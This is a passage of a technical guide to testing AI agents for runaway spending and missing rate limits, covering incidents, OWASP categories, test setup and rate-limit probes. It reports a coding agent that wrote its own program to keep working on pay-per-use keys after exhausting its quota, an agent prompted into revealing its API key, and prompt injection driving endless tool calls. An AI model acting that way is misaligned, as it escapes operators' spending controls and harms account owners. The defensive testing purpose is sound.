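# Testing AI agents for resource exhaustion and missing rate limits

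## What resource limits and rate limits do in an agent system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out, and reads the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, reconcile accounts and write code, sometimes for hours at a stretch. This work incurs fees for the model and any other paid services, and it uses memory and disk space on the agent's own server. No person approves each charge or use of resources, so operators rely on limits, which are rules in software that refuse or halt work once use passes a set amount. If a limit is missing or does not work, a single faulty or hostile task can run up a large bill or take the service down for everyone else.

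The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, calls this weakness unbounded consumption. An attacker can exploit it to make a service unavailable (denial of service) or to make the owner pay for unwanted computation, even if the service stays up (denial of wallet). Much overuse involves no attacker. Testers look for the weakness by giving an agent work that should hit a limit and measuring how much the agent consumes before anything stops it.

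### Where an agent spends

Most agents do not run their own model. They send text to a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program makes requests of another). The provider bills by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. A run goes through these stages:

1. A user or another program sends a request. The agent's server opens a session, a sequence of exchanges that share one conversation history, and keeps that history in memory or on disk.
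2. The agent's software assembles the text for the model: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the history so far, the new request. The provider bills all of it as input tokens. The software normally sends the history again each time, so later calls tend to cost more than earlier ones.
3. The model generates an answer or a choice of action, and the provider bills that as output tokens. Some models also generate reasoning that the customer never sees and still pays for. The call takes time, and it draws on the allowance of requests and tokens per minute that the provider grants to the customer's account.
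4. The software carries out the action, which is known as a tool call. A script uses processor time, memory and disk on the agent's server. A web search, a text message or a rented cloud machine brings a fee from another company, on another invoice.
5. The software adds the result to the history and usually to a log. A long result takes up storage now and adds input tokens to every later call in the run.
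6. If the model has chosen a further action, the software returns to stage 2. If the model has given a final answer, the run ends.

Each model call within a run is a step. Some agents can also start other agents, each with its own loop.

The model's output determines whether stage 6 ends the run. A model that keeps choosing another action keeps the loop going, so the surrounding software or the provider has to enforce the stopping rule. The shared allowance in stage 3 is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. An agent stuck in a loop can use up the account's tokens for the minute, and the provider then refuses calls from every other program on the account, including those that were working correctly.

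### What each limit counts

Limits differ in what they count, and overuse gets past a limit by growing in some quantity that the limit does not count.

| Limit | What it counts | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per unit of time, for a given user, key, address or customer | Floods and sudden bursts | Slow overuse that stays under the rate for days; a few very expensive requests, if it counts only requests |
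| Quota | Total use over a longer period, such as a day or month | Slow accumulation | A burst that uses the whole allowance in minutes; use through a second account or key |
| Spending cap | Money | Further paid work, whatever the cause, once spending reaches the sum | Calls already in progress; fees from companies outside the cap; use that costs no money, such as memory |
| Step cap | Model calls or tool calls in one run | Endless loops | A few very expensive steps; many runs at once |
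| Timeout | Elapsed time for one call or one run | Stalled tools and runs that drag on | Anything fast and expensive |

The table omits alerts because they don't stop anything. An alert only notifies people that spending has passed a threshold, so its value depends on how quickly someone responds.

A step cap does not reliably limit spending, though people often use it for that. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) rebuilt a retry loop from a public bug report and ran it under five common controls with a budget of about half a cent. Three of the controls were the step caps that come with the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They limited the number of calls as intended, but with a model that wrote long answers, the cost reached as much as 1,395% of the budget. The other two, a cost counter inside the program and a proxy between the agent and the provider, did track spending, but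 they checked the total only after each call had returned, so they let one call too many through before refusing the next.

Khan's own alternative reserves a cautious estimate of the cost before each call and refuses the call if the budget cannot cover it. It never overspent in these tests. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimate also never overspent with a single agent, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from checking the budget before each call. The default estimate reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost, and that money is unavailable for other uses while each call is in progress. Khan also excludes models with hidden reasoning from the guarantee because providers bill for reasoning tokens that the caller's output limit does not cover.

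Agents that share a budget can overspend it if two of them read the balance before either has deducted what it will use, because both then go ahead. In Khan's tests of this situation, agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter and in none with a counter that made them take turns. A test that runs one agent at a time will miss this problem.

A limit may also fail to do what its label suggests. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a coding agent that used up its subscription allowance and then wrote its own program to continue working through pay-per-use keys. The subscription quota had worked, but it did not cover those keys. That one day cost about $453. The organisation had set a $600 spending limit, alerts at 80% and 100% of that limit, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic card recharges, yet July closed at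 $812.47. This is one customer's account, but it gives testers a good reason not to accept a figure on a settings page as proof that paid work stops there.

Even a working limit can cause an outage if many customers share it. If all of an agent's customers draw on a single spending cap, an attacker who exhausts it costs the owner no more than the capped amount but locks out every other customer until someone raises the cap. Separate limits for each user or customer confine the damage to the account that caused it, and an overall cap limits total spending if an attacker opens many accounts.

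### Faults, stolen keys and attackers

Overuse can result from an accidental fault, a thief using the owner's key, or an attacker feeding the agent hostile input. The difference matters to a tester because different limits apply to each cause.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes the clearest case of a fault, drawing on *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. An accounting agent went into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions. That is over four calls a second at an average of roughly $3.30 each. A rate limit of one call a second would have limited the agent to 3,600 calls in an hour, which would still have cost about $12,000 at the same average price. Only a limit on total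 steps or total spending would have ended the run.

Churchill (2026) describes the trigger in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a company blog post about the same case. The agent found a corrupted empty value in a ledger, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Churchill recommends a limit that the software checks before every paid action, instead of a dashboard that reports the loss afterwards, and the speed of the incident supports that. Churchill also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, since there was no adversary. This seems wrong, or at least too narrow a view of testing, because a tester could trigger the loop without an attacker by giving the agent a damaged record or making the formatting tool return an error every time.

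These faults also affect private customers. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Reed Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes coming home from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. By Albergotti's account, a coding agent on a home computer had been reviewing the same data repeatedly. Albergotti had never set a limit on the automatic top-ups and did not check the machine while away. The charges came to just under $500, and OpenAI did not refund them.

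Someone who steals an API key, the secret string that identifies the account to charge, can call the model directly. This bypasses the agent, so the agent's step cap, timeouts and per-user rate limits have no effect. Only limits that the provider enforces on the key or the account still apply.

According to Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, somebody obtained a Google Cloud key belonging to a team of three developers in Mexico and used it on 11 and 12 February 2026, mainly for Google's Gemini 3 Pro text and image models. The charges came to $82,314.44, against a usual monthly bill of about $180. The figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* reports the same sums. It also reports that developers had placed such keys in public web pages because the keys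 only identified a project for billing. When someone later switched on the Gemini service in the same project, those keys gained access to it with no explicit warning.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a fuller account of its own loss (METR, 2026). In March 2026 an attacker found a researcher's web application whose login check had silently turned off, and prompted an agent in the application to reveal its API key. The attacker used the key on publicly available models for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no cash.

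METR's explanation of why nobody noticed is more useful to a tester than the sum involved. Its staff were used to heavy token use and frequent rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, so real warning signs did not stand out. Not all users of the internal dashboard could see data on rate-limited requests. METR was not paying for the tokens, so spending had no natural limit, and at the time it was not possible to set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

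Other victims have lost comparable amounts faster. Security professionals call the use of stolen AI access "LLMjacking" (LLM for large language model). eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that, according to Google, such attacks have generated more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges.

The cost figures for attacks that exploit an agent's own loop come from a demonstration, not an actual loss. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a test in which the security company Forcepoint had a research assistant read a source seeded with endless "related topics". An agent without limits followed them through 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. Another agent had a call budget, a cap on how deep it could follow leads, and a circuit breaker, which halts a run when the agent's behaviour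 crosses a set threshold. It made one call, for $0.02.

Forcepoint chose both the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of two cents a call for the demonstration, so the $10 is the product of the two and does not measure what an attack would cost. Because the protected agent had all its controls on at once, the result does not separate their effects. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this scenario in the real world. The simulation does show that hostile content can reach the loop without the attacker sending the agent a request, so a rate limit on users would not count that attacker.

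### What a catalogue of overruns found about causes

Khan's catalogue of overruns gives a better idea of which faults are common than single incidents do. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and found 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. The catalogue also includes 47 related entries in which users asked for a missing control, maintainers admitted that one was missing, or the case was unclear.

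Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the operator could not see properly. Growing context (the text that the agent sends to the model) and growing storage accounted for 13 each. In 12 entries the framework lacked a working budget control, and in 11 the problem came from agents handing work to other agents. Six involved settings that the software silently dropped on the way to the provider, and the remaining six involved the unexpected cost of images and other media.

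The ranking is rough. A second person sorted the same entries without seeing Khan's choices, and the two agreed only moderately on the mechanism. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so Khan calls the grouping exploratory. Agreement on the group for invisible cost was much higher, at 0.78. Khan also writes that the catalogue most often records a well-meant check that fails when agents run in parallel, but this doesn't fit the paper's own counts, which put 11 entries in that group.

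The catalogue also cannot show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for their complaints about budgets and the catalogue includes no closed commercial products. In a separate set of 20 popular projects, chosen without that filter, 12 had at least one candidate case. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to a few badly written frameworks, though only one person classified the cases in this second set. The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 for a single user, is small compared with the accounting agent's, but companies with five-figure losses probably do not report them on public issue trackers.

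Maintainers often fixed a reported bug within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone caught the overrun before a user had paid for it. This is expected in a collection of bug reports, where overruns caught earlier would rarely appear. Still, a tester can reproduce the most common mechanism, an agent retrying a failed tool call, with little effort before release.

Surveys suggest that overruns are widespread, though firms that sell help with the problem have an interest in reporting this. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) surveyed managers of cloud spending at large companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It found that 97% of their organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. That figure could include trivial overruns, so the 36% that reported a material effect on budget or operations is more informative.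 Controls that automatically stop a repeating agent were the least used safeguard in the survey, present in 32% of organisations.

### How OWASP and CWE classify the weakness

Testers usually label a finding with a category from a public list, and the label for this weakness has changed several times. OWASP's 2019 list of API risks ranked it fourth, as Lack of Resources and Rate Limiting. The 2023 edition kept the rank but renamed it Unrestricted Resource Consumption. SC Media judged the content only slightly redefined, but the new name reflects a shift in emphasis. According to OWASP's release notes, quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, the category now places more emphasis on the consumption of resources than on the pace at which they run out.

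The 2023 entry is the most practical of OWASP's texts on the subject because it names the limits to look for. In the English wording that *Unrestricted Resource Consumption* reproduces, an API is vulnerable if at least one of these is missing or has an unsuitable value, whether too low or too high:

- execution timeouts
- maximum allocable memory
- maximum number of file descriptors (in effect, open files and connections)
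- maximum number of processes
- maximum upload file size
- number of operations in a single request
- number of records per page in a single response
- spending limit with outside service providers

The list does not include tokens or model calls because it covers APIs in general. Its closest equivalent to a step cap for an agent is the limit on operations in a single request, because one user message can trigger dozens of model calls.

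The Japanese translation, *API4:2023 制限のないリソース消費 (Unrestricted Resource Consumption)*, gives the entry's example scenarios in full, and they apply quite directly to agents. In one, an attacker scripts tens of thousands of password resets, each of which costs the company $0.05 for a text message, and the company loses thousands of dollars within minutes. In another, the service has a rate limit, but the attacker packs many image uploads into one request, which the limit counts only once, and the server runs out of memory. In a third, which involves no attacker, a file grows from under 15 GB to 18 GB, too large for the caching service, and the monthly bill rises from $13 to $8,000 with no cost alert or maximum in place. OWASP advises setting a spending limit with every outside provider, and a billing alert only where a limit is impossible.

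OWASP keeps a separate list for applications built on language models. Its first edition had an entry on availability, Model Denial of Service. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* traces the 2025 entry, Unbounded Consumption, back to it. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the weakness as an application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one use of the model to produce output. Besides denial of service and degraded service, the newer entry also covers economic loss and the theft of a model through mass querying. A tester who reports against this category should state which of those harms the test covered, because a test of spending limits may not show whether a model can be stolen.

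Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth in the 2025 list to sixth in the edition that OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, a vote among practitioners counted for 75% of the new ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents for the other 25%, whereas earlier editions used only the vote. The entry rose because practitioners now give more weight to the exhaustion of resources and budgets. Its rank is therefore good evidence of what specialists worry about, but weaker evidence of how often unbounded consumption occurs.

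The project leads also say that the list treats the model as a component inside an application, and that once a model acts through tools and carries memory between sessions, OWASP's separate Top 10 for agentic applications covers the risk. But the two lists overlap. For example, Forcepoint took its runaway research assistant from a scenario in the 2026 list for LLM applications.

Many vulnerability reports also cite the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software flaws. The training-lab entry *unrestricted resource consumption* links two of its classes to OWASP's 2023 API category. CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, is the broader class and applies to excessive use from any cause, including a limit that exists but fails. CWE-770, Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling, applies when an agent or API has no limit at the point where it allocates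 the resource.

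## Preparing the test: access, safety, expected limits and a baseline

A probe is one or more automated test inputs aimed at one suspected weakness. Before sending any probes, a tester has to decide whose behaviour to imitate, how much of the system to observe, and how to keep the test from causing an outage. To judge the results, the tester also needs a record of the limits the owner expects to hold and of the resources the agent uses on ordinary work.

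The example from here on is an invented agent, a research assistant with a paid web search tool and a file download tool. Each run starts with a 2,000-token prompt that includes the user's question. The agent's API accepts 60 requests a minute from each key, and each request starts one run. Nothing caps the number of steps. The prices, also invented, are $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.01 per search.

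### Choosing the threat model

A threat model states who or what might cause the overuse, and what they can reach. This is usually a user who sends prompts. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues assumed a remote attacker who could use only an agent's public web interface. With the tool AgentDoS, they found 36 previously unknown weaknesses in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, so this attacker does not need special access to do harm. A tester who adopts the same model should work from an ordinary customer's account. It also helps to decide beforehand whether the attacker may open several accounts.

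Overuse can also start with content that the agent reads. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers adversaries who push an agent into resource-intensive tool calls through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model processes) or by tampering with the data that a tool returns. The user may be innocent and the request may look normal, so the tester needs control of a web page or a tool result. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents, deals with attacks that increase the agent's reasoning or tool use but leave its answer correct. A tester who checks only the answers will miss these attacks, but comparing the agent's reasoning and tool use with normal levels can reveal them.

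Ordinary use sometimes exhausts resources without an attacker. *Agentic QA*, a forum post by Saurabh_Kumar_, describes an agent that spent about $50 of OpenAI credits overnight while repeating that it was checking something. According to the post, a basic iteration check missed the loop because the phrasing changed slightly each time. The check presumably looked for repeated text, since a step count would not depend on phrasing. PolicyLayer lists accidental causes such as retry loops, a badly defined stopping condition and tools that return results one page at a time. To test for these, the tester breaks the tools instead of writing hostile prompts, for example by making the download tool fail every time or the search tool always offer another page.

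The theft of an API key calls for a separate check of the provider's limits on that key.

One test can use several threat models, but the tester should report the results for each separately, because a limit that stops a hostile customer may not stop a hostile web page.

### Choosing the level of access

In black-box testing, the tester sees only the responses, error messages and response times that a customer sees. This is enough to check whether the research assistant's API refuses the 61st request in a minute, but the tester usually can't see token counts, tool calls, or the server's memory and disk use.

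The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found this problem in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems. PyRIT could record what a model wrote about using a tool, but it could not observe whether the agent had used it. If an agent reported that it had stopped while its software kept retrying a download, PyRIT would log only the agent's report.

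Luo and colleagues suggest that black-box testers could use response time as a sign of resource use. It is a weak sign, though, because a slow answer may only mean that the provider is busy, and an agent that runs twenty searches at once can answer quickly and still use a lot of resources.

Grey-box testing adds logs, token counts and server readings, so the tester can trace a cost to a particular step and see whether work continues after the user has received an answer. This is usually the best starting point for owners testing their own agent, because most of these records already exist and any finding about money depends on them. But the records cover only what the agent did during the test, so they don't show an expensive tool that no probe reached.

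White-box testing adds the source code, where a tester can look for missing limits before running anything, but this search can produce many more candidates than real weaknesses. AgentDoS identified 2,025 places in the code of the 20 agents where stored data might grow without a limit, then found the 36 weaknesses by running the agents. Luo and colleagues examined a random sample of 103 places that the tool had not flagged after testing and found that users had no control over about 95% of them. Source code can also make an agent look less protected than it is, because the provider or a gateway in front of the agent may enforce a limit that is not in the code.

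The labels vary between fields. Luo and colleagues call AgentDoS "grey-box" because it uses feedback from the running program to improve its prompts. But AgentDoS needs the source code, so it is a white-box method by the definitions above.

### Making the test safe

A successful probe can run up a bill, fill a disk or use up a quota that other programs share. Testers have good safeguards against this, but each one can also hide a weakness that the test is meant to find.

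**An isolated copy.** cph-sec's *Model DoS and Resource Exhaustion*, a security-testing handbook, advises testing only in dedicated environments where the tester pays the bill and controls the infrastructure. Luo and colleagues ran each agent in a container, a sealed software environment with its own memory and disk. Each agent got 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk unless its developers had stated a minimum. The researchers ran AgentDoS on a separate machine and hosted their large test files themselves.

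If a copy of the production system lacks the gateway that enforces the rate limit, the tester will report a missing limit that customers do have. If the copy has no other customers, the tester cannot see one customer using up everyone else's allowance. Disk space also affects the result, because one of Luo and colleagues' 30 GB test files would overwhelm a 10 GB disk but not a server with a terabyte free. Testers should list how the copy differs from production and report amounts, such as gigabytes written per hour, along with any crash.

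**Permission.** The owner's consent is not enough if the agent runs on another company's cloud or calls another company's model. Microsoft's security testing rules, which cover its Azure cloud and its generative AI service, prohibit denial-of-service testing and automated testing that generates excessive traffic. On Azure, Microsoft also prohibits tests that might "determine, demonstrate, or simulate" a denial-of-service attack. Customers who want to test how they would withstand a distributed flood, which comes from many machines at once, can use simulation partners that Microsoft has approved. OpenAI's *Red teaming* restricts the company's own testing service to assets that the customer owns or has express authorisation to test.

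A tester can often avoid flooding the system by lowering the limit on the test copy. If the copy accepts only five requests a minute, six are enough to check that it refuses the last one. This confirms that the refusal works, but not that production uses the right limit or that the counter stays accurate under heavy traffic. Microsoft's wording is broad enough that a tester should ask before trying even this on Azure, or run the copy elsewhere. The report should list anything the permission excludes as untested.

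**A spending cap on the test.** The test should have its own key and spending cap, on an account that production does not use. AgentDoS consumed an average of 9.32 million tokens per agent, at an estimated cost of $44.30, so a thorough test need not be expensive. However, the test's cap may take effect before the agent's own. If the owner expects the research assistant to stop at $50 a day and the test has a cap of $20, every expensive run will end at $20 and the tester will learn nothing about the $50 limit. The tester has to raise the test's cap or lower the agent's, and should record what ended each run.

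The testing tool's own settings can interfere in the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance's scripts for PyRIT, for instance, included a rate limit for each target. If that setting is lower than the agent's own limit, a flood probe will never reach the agent's limit.

**Stop rules.** AgentDoS spent at most 20 minutes on each suspect place in the code. It moved on after three minutes if no prompt had reached the place or if resource use had grown by less than 20 MB. It would therefore have skipped a leak just below that threshold, which would grow by almost 400 MB an hour and fill a 10 GB disk in just over 25 hours.

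Luo and colleagues found one such slow case in RAGFlow, an agent that stored model outputs of about 2 KB each. Exhausting it would have taken more than 24 hours of continuous requests, so they classed it as impractical to exploit. That is reasonable when considering an attacker, but less so for an agent that runs unattended for months. An overnight run at an ordinary pace would help reveal this kind of slow buildup.

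**Simulated paid tools.** A simulated search tool returns prepared results and costs nothing to call. It should add the fee the real tool would charge to a running total, or the test will understate the cost of a loop. It should also be able to return errors, very long results and endless pages of results, because a tool that always returns a short, clean result will never set off a retry loop. A simulation cannot show whether the search company would enforce its own spending limit.

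SecureTheCloud Labs recommends reviewing loops with made-up workflow states, without running live agents or tools. This avoids charges and can reveal a missing stopping condition, but checking whether an existing one works requires running the software.

### Writing down the expected limits

A probe can show that an agent made 200 model calls, but 200 is too many only if someone has decided what the agent should need. The tester should therefore agree a table of limits with the owner before the test, covering everything that costs money or can run out. For the invented research assistant, it might look like this:

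| Resource | Expected limit | Applies to | Enforced by | What happens when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 a minute | Each API key | The agent's API | The API refuses requests until the next minute |
| Steps | 20 a run | Every run | Nothing | The run continues |
| Output tokens | 4,000 a model call | Every call | The provider, using a setting sent with the call | The provider cuts the answer short |
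| Downloaded files | 1 GB a session | Each session | Unknown; the owner assumes the download tool | Unknown |
| Model spending | $50 a day | The whole account | The provider's spending cap | The provider refuses calls for all customers |

The owner expects no run to exceed 20 steps, but nothing enforces that limit, so filling in the table has already produced a finding. A probe is still worthwhile to learn how far a run can go and what it costs. Downloads are an obvious target for another probe because the owner is unsure about them.

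Exact limits make the later tests much easier. For example, a tester can check each of the three measures that AutoGPT's developers added after Luo and colleagues reported a weakness in the agent: a 100 MB limit on each download, a 1 GB limit on each execution directory, and automatic deletion of the directory after the task.

Implied limits are harder to check. In another agent, Luo and colleagues found a 30-second download timeout that limited files to roughly 300 MB. That implies a speed of about 10 MB a second, so the same timeout would allow about 3 GB on a connection ten times faster. The table should record both the timeout and the largest file the owner will accept.

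Ready-made tests come with their own limits, which may not match the owner's. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* gives an example for the open-source testing tool promptfoo in which an answer passes if it is shorter than 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 to 330 tokens at three to four characters a token. The research assistant could fail this test with an ordinary answer, or with one that the provider had correctly cut off at 4,000 tokens.

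### Recording a baseline

The baseline is the agent's resource use on ordinary tasks. The tester runs a sample of realistic tasks, including the longest that customers regularly send, and records the tokens, steps, time and cost of each. These are invented figures for the research assistant:

| Per run | Typical task | Longest of 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 | 9 |
| Input tokens | 25,000 | 72,000 |
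| Output tokens | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Searches | 2 | 4 |
| Time | 40 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Total cost | $0.085 | $0.211 |

In this example, each model call produces 300 output tokens and each tool result adds 1,200 tokens, so the history grows by 1,500 tokens a step. The five calls of a typical task send 2,000, 3,500, 5,000, 6,500 and 8,000 input tokens, or 25,000 in all. At the invented prices, the input costs $0.05, the output $0.015 and the two searches $0.02. The longest task has less than twice as many steps as the typical one but uses nearly three times as many input tokens, so a baseline that counts only steps would be a poor guide to cost.

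Testers need to measure memory and disk use at several points. Luo and colleagues took readings before each chat, at peak use during the chat, and afterwards. The rise to the peak is the most that one chat adds at any moment, and the difference between before and after is the amount still in use once the chat ends. A tester who measures only at the end will miss a brief spike that could crash a smaller server.

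Timing the first token of each answer separately from the whole answer is also useful, because cph-sec lists a sudden rise in first-token delay as a sign of an exhausted service.

The same task can take a different number of steps each time, so the tester should run each task repeatedly. Luo and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. A zero temperature makes probes easier to compare, but the tester should measure the baseline at the setting customers get, because occasional long runs are part of normal use and matter when setting thresholds later.

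Someone should also read the most expensive baseline runs. If the agent already has a retry fault, the baseline will include it and make it look normal. METR's staff overlooked the theft of their key partly because heavy use and rate-limit errors had become routine.

### What published scanners cover

Several companies offer ready-made probes, which do not all test the same resources. Giskard's *Denial Of Service* lists one probe for responses that are very long or take a lot of computation, and another for long reasoning. Promptfoo's *Reasoning DoS Plugin* also documents a probe for long reasoning. Sauter adds a probe that uses repetition to produce long outputs, and an option for checking rate limits by repeating requests.

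Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes a penetration test, in which Aikido attacks a customer's system with permission. The test covers runaway cost, delay and token use, unbounded recursion, repeated retries and expensive external actions. Aikido says the exact tests depend on the scope and which tools it can reach.

Akto's coverage is harder to establish. Akash's *Introducing Agent Probe* lists denial-of-service patterns, infinite loops and runaway agents among its targets. Borah's *Akto Delivers Complete Coverage across the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* claims that more than 4,000 probes cover every category in three OWASP lists, one of which includes unbounded consumption. But Akto's product documentation, *Test*, lists eight categories of agent test, none of them specifically about resource use. Akto's *Find your API Security Test* has a category for missing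 resource and rate limits, but it is in a separate library for ordinary APIs. A buyer should ask which probes test for overuse and what they measure.

In the table below, a dash means that the published descriptions don't mention a specific test. The tool may still be able to run a test that the tester writes.

| Tool | Request floods | Long outputs | Long reasoning | Tool loops | Server resources |
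|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard | – | Yes | Yes | – | General mention of computation |
| Promptfoo | Yes, by repeating requests | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Aikido | – | Yes, as token use | – | Yes | – |
| Akto | Yes, in the API library | – | – | Yes | – |

The table omits two well-known tools, garak and PyRIT, because their published descriptions show no probe for this weakness. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives examples from a collection of more than 190 probes, none of which concerns resource exhaustion. Garak's agent probe looks for ways to manipulate tools and is off by default. Garak also prompts models to repeat words indefinitely, much as promptfoo does, but NVIDIA designed those probes to find leaked data, so a model could pass them and still produce a very long, expensive answer. The Cloud Security Alliance credits PyRIT with tracking resource consumption, but its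 test cases concern matters such as permissions, false memories and the misuse of tools.

General-purpose software can fill some of the gaps. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists JMeter and Gatling, which generate heavy traffic, and Toxiproxy, which simulates faulty network connections. For the research assistant, promptfoo could supply probes for long outputs and reasoning, and JMeter could test the limit of 60 requests a minute. The tester would still have to build the failing search and download tools, and read memory and disk use from the server itself.

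## Testing limits on the number of requests

The owner of the research assistant expects its API to accept at most 60 requests a minute from each key. Sending 61 and looking for a refusal tests only one pattern of requests. Services count requests in different ways, so a limit that stops one pattern may let another through. Knowing the common counting methods helps a tester choose which patterns to send.

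### How services count requests

A fixed window divides time into equal periods and counts the requests in each, starting from zero. The research assistant's API appears to work this way, since its owner expects it to refuse excess requests until the next minute. The method needs few computing resources, but it allows bursts above the limit at the boundary between windows. If a caller sends 60 requests just before a new minute begins and 60 just after, the API counts them in separate windows and accepts all 120 within seconds.

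A sliding window closes this gap by counting the requests in the 60 seconds before each new one. It needs more memory than a fixed window because the server has to store the time of every recent request. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) puts the memory needed for a million users with a limit of 100 requests each at 800 MB, compared with 16 MB for a fixed window.

Some sliding windows are approximate. ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's framework for building web services, divides the window into segments and restores each segment's requests to the caller all at once. Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson, in *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core*, give the example of a 30-second window with three segments and a limit of 100 requests. A caller who sends 100 requests at the end of the first ten-second segment gets that allowance back at second 30, so the service can accept 200 requests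 in just over 20 seconds.

A token bucket gives each caller a store of tokens that refills at a steady rate. Each request normally takes one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. These tokens are permissions to send a request, not the model tokens that providers bill for. A bucket that holds *C* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a second admits at most *C* + *r* × *t* requests in *t* seconds. If it holds 20 and refills at one a second, it can admit 20 + 60 = 80 requests in the first minute, although its long-run rate is 60 a minute. In *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025) used a bucket of 100 that refilled at 80 a minute. It admitted 500 requests in five minutes, which matches the formula.

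A concurrency limit restricts the number of requests in progress at once, rather than the number per minute. It matters more for agents than for most services because agent runs are long. A typical run of the research assistant lasts 40 seconds, so a caller who starts 60 runs a minute has about 40 in progress at any moment, each using memory on the server.

### The probe sequence

The table shows how many requests each of four probes would get through, assuming each probe starts with a full allowance and refused requests do not count towards the limit. Both windows allow 60 requests a minute, and the bucket is the one described above.

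| Requests sent from one key | Fixed window | Sliding window | Token bucket | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 at once | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 70 at once, early in a minute | 60 | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 a second for ten minutes | 600 | 600 | 620 | 1,200 |
| 60 in the two seconds before a new minute, 60 in the two seconds after | 120 | 60 | 24 | 120 |

A burst of 15 can't show whether the API has a limit, because every design accepts it, including one with no limit. The burst of 70 is the quickest useful test. If the first refusal comes much earlier than the 61st request, the limit may still be correct. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that the company's API, which uses token buckets, might enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, and an application's API may do the same.

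The sustained run measures the average rate, which a burst test cannot measure, but it can be expensive. At the baseline cost of $0.085 a run, 600 accepted requests cost $51, and 1,200 cost $102 if there is no limit. Connecting the test copy to a simulated model avoids most of this cost and keeps the provider's own limits from affecting the result.

The tester should also find out whether refused requests count toward the limit. Farkiani and colleagues write that they do in most implementations, and OpenAI confirms this for its per-minute limits. A caller who keeps sending after a refusal may therefore get far fewer than 600 requests accepted, or stay locked out indefinitely. To measure recovery, the tester stops sending, waits for the stated time and tries a single request.

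The tester needs the burst of 70 to interpret the burst across a boundary, because all 120 requests get through both with a fixed window and with no limit. Windows do not always start on the minute, so the tester may have to repeat the burst across a boundary at several offsets.

The next probe sends the 70 requests in parallel, over separate connections and in separate sessions. Guan warns that a request counter can fail like the shared budget in Khan's tests, counting two simultaneous requests as one. If the API accepts 60 requests when they arrive one after another but 68 when they arrive together, such miscounting is a likely cause. The tester should repeat the probe several times because the error depends on timing.

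A small excess over the limit is not always worth reporting. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* warns that rate limiting on its gateway, a server that passes requests on to an API, is "never completely accurate". An excess that grows with the number of parallel connections is more serious because a caller can keep increasing it by opening more connections. Microsoft's gateway also keeps a separate rate counter in each region, so a caller who can reach three regions gets three allowances, which a test copy with a single gateway will not reveal.

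A tester who controls the copy can also disconnect the database that holds the counters and see whether the API still accepts requests. Guan argues that losing a few counts during a network failure is better than refusing all legitimate traffic. That is sensible for a cheap service but less convincing for an agent, because every extra request can start a paid run.

### What the limit applies to

To interpret a limit of 60 requests a minute, a tester needs to know who shares it. RFC 6585, which defines the usual "too many requests" response, does not specify how the server identifies the user or counts requests, according to the extract in devtool.tech's *429 Too Many Requests*.

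To find out, the tester uses up the allowance with one key and immediately sends more requests with one thing changed:

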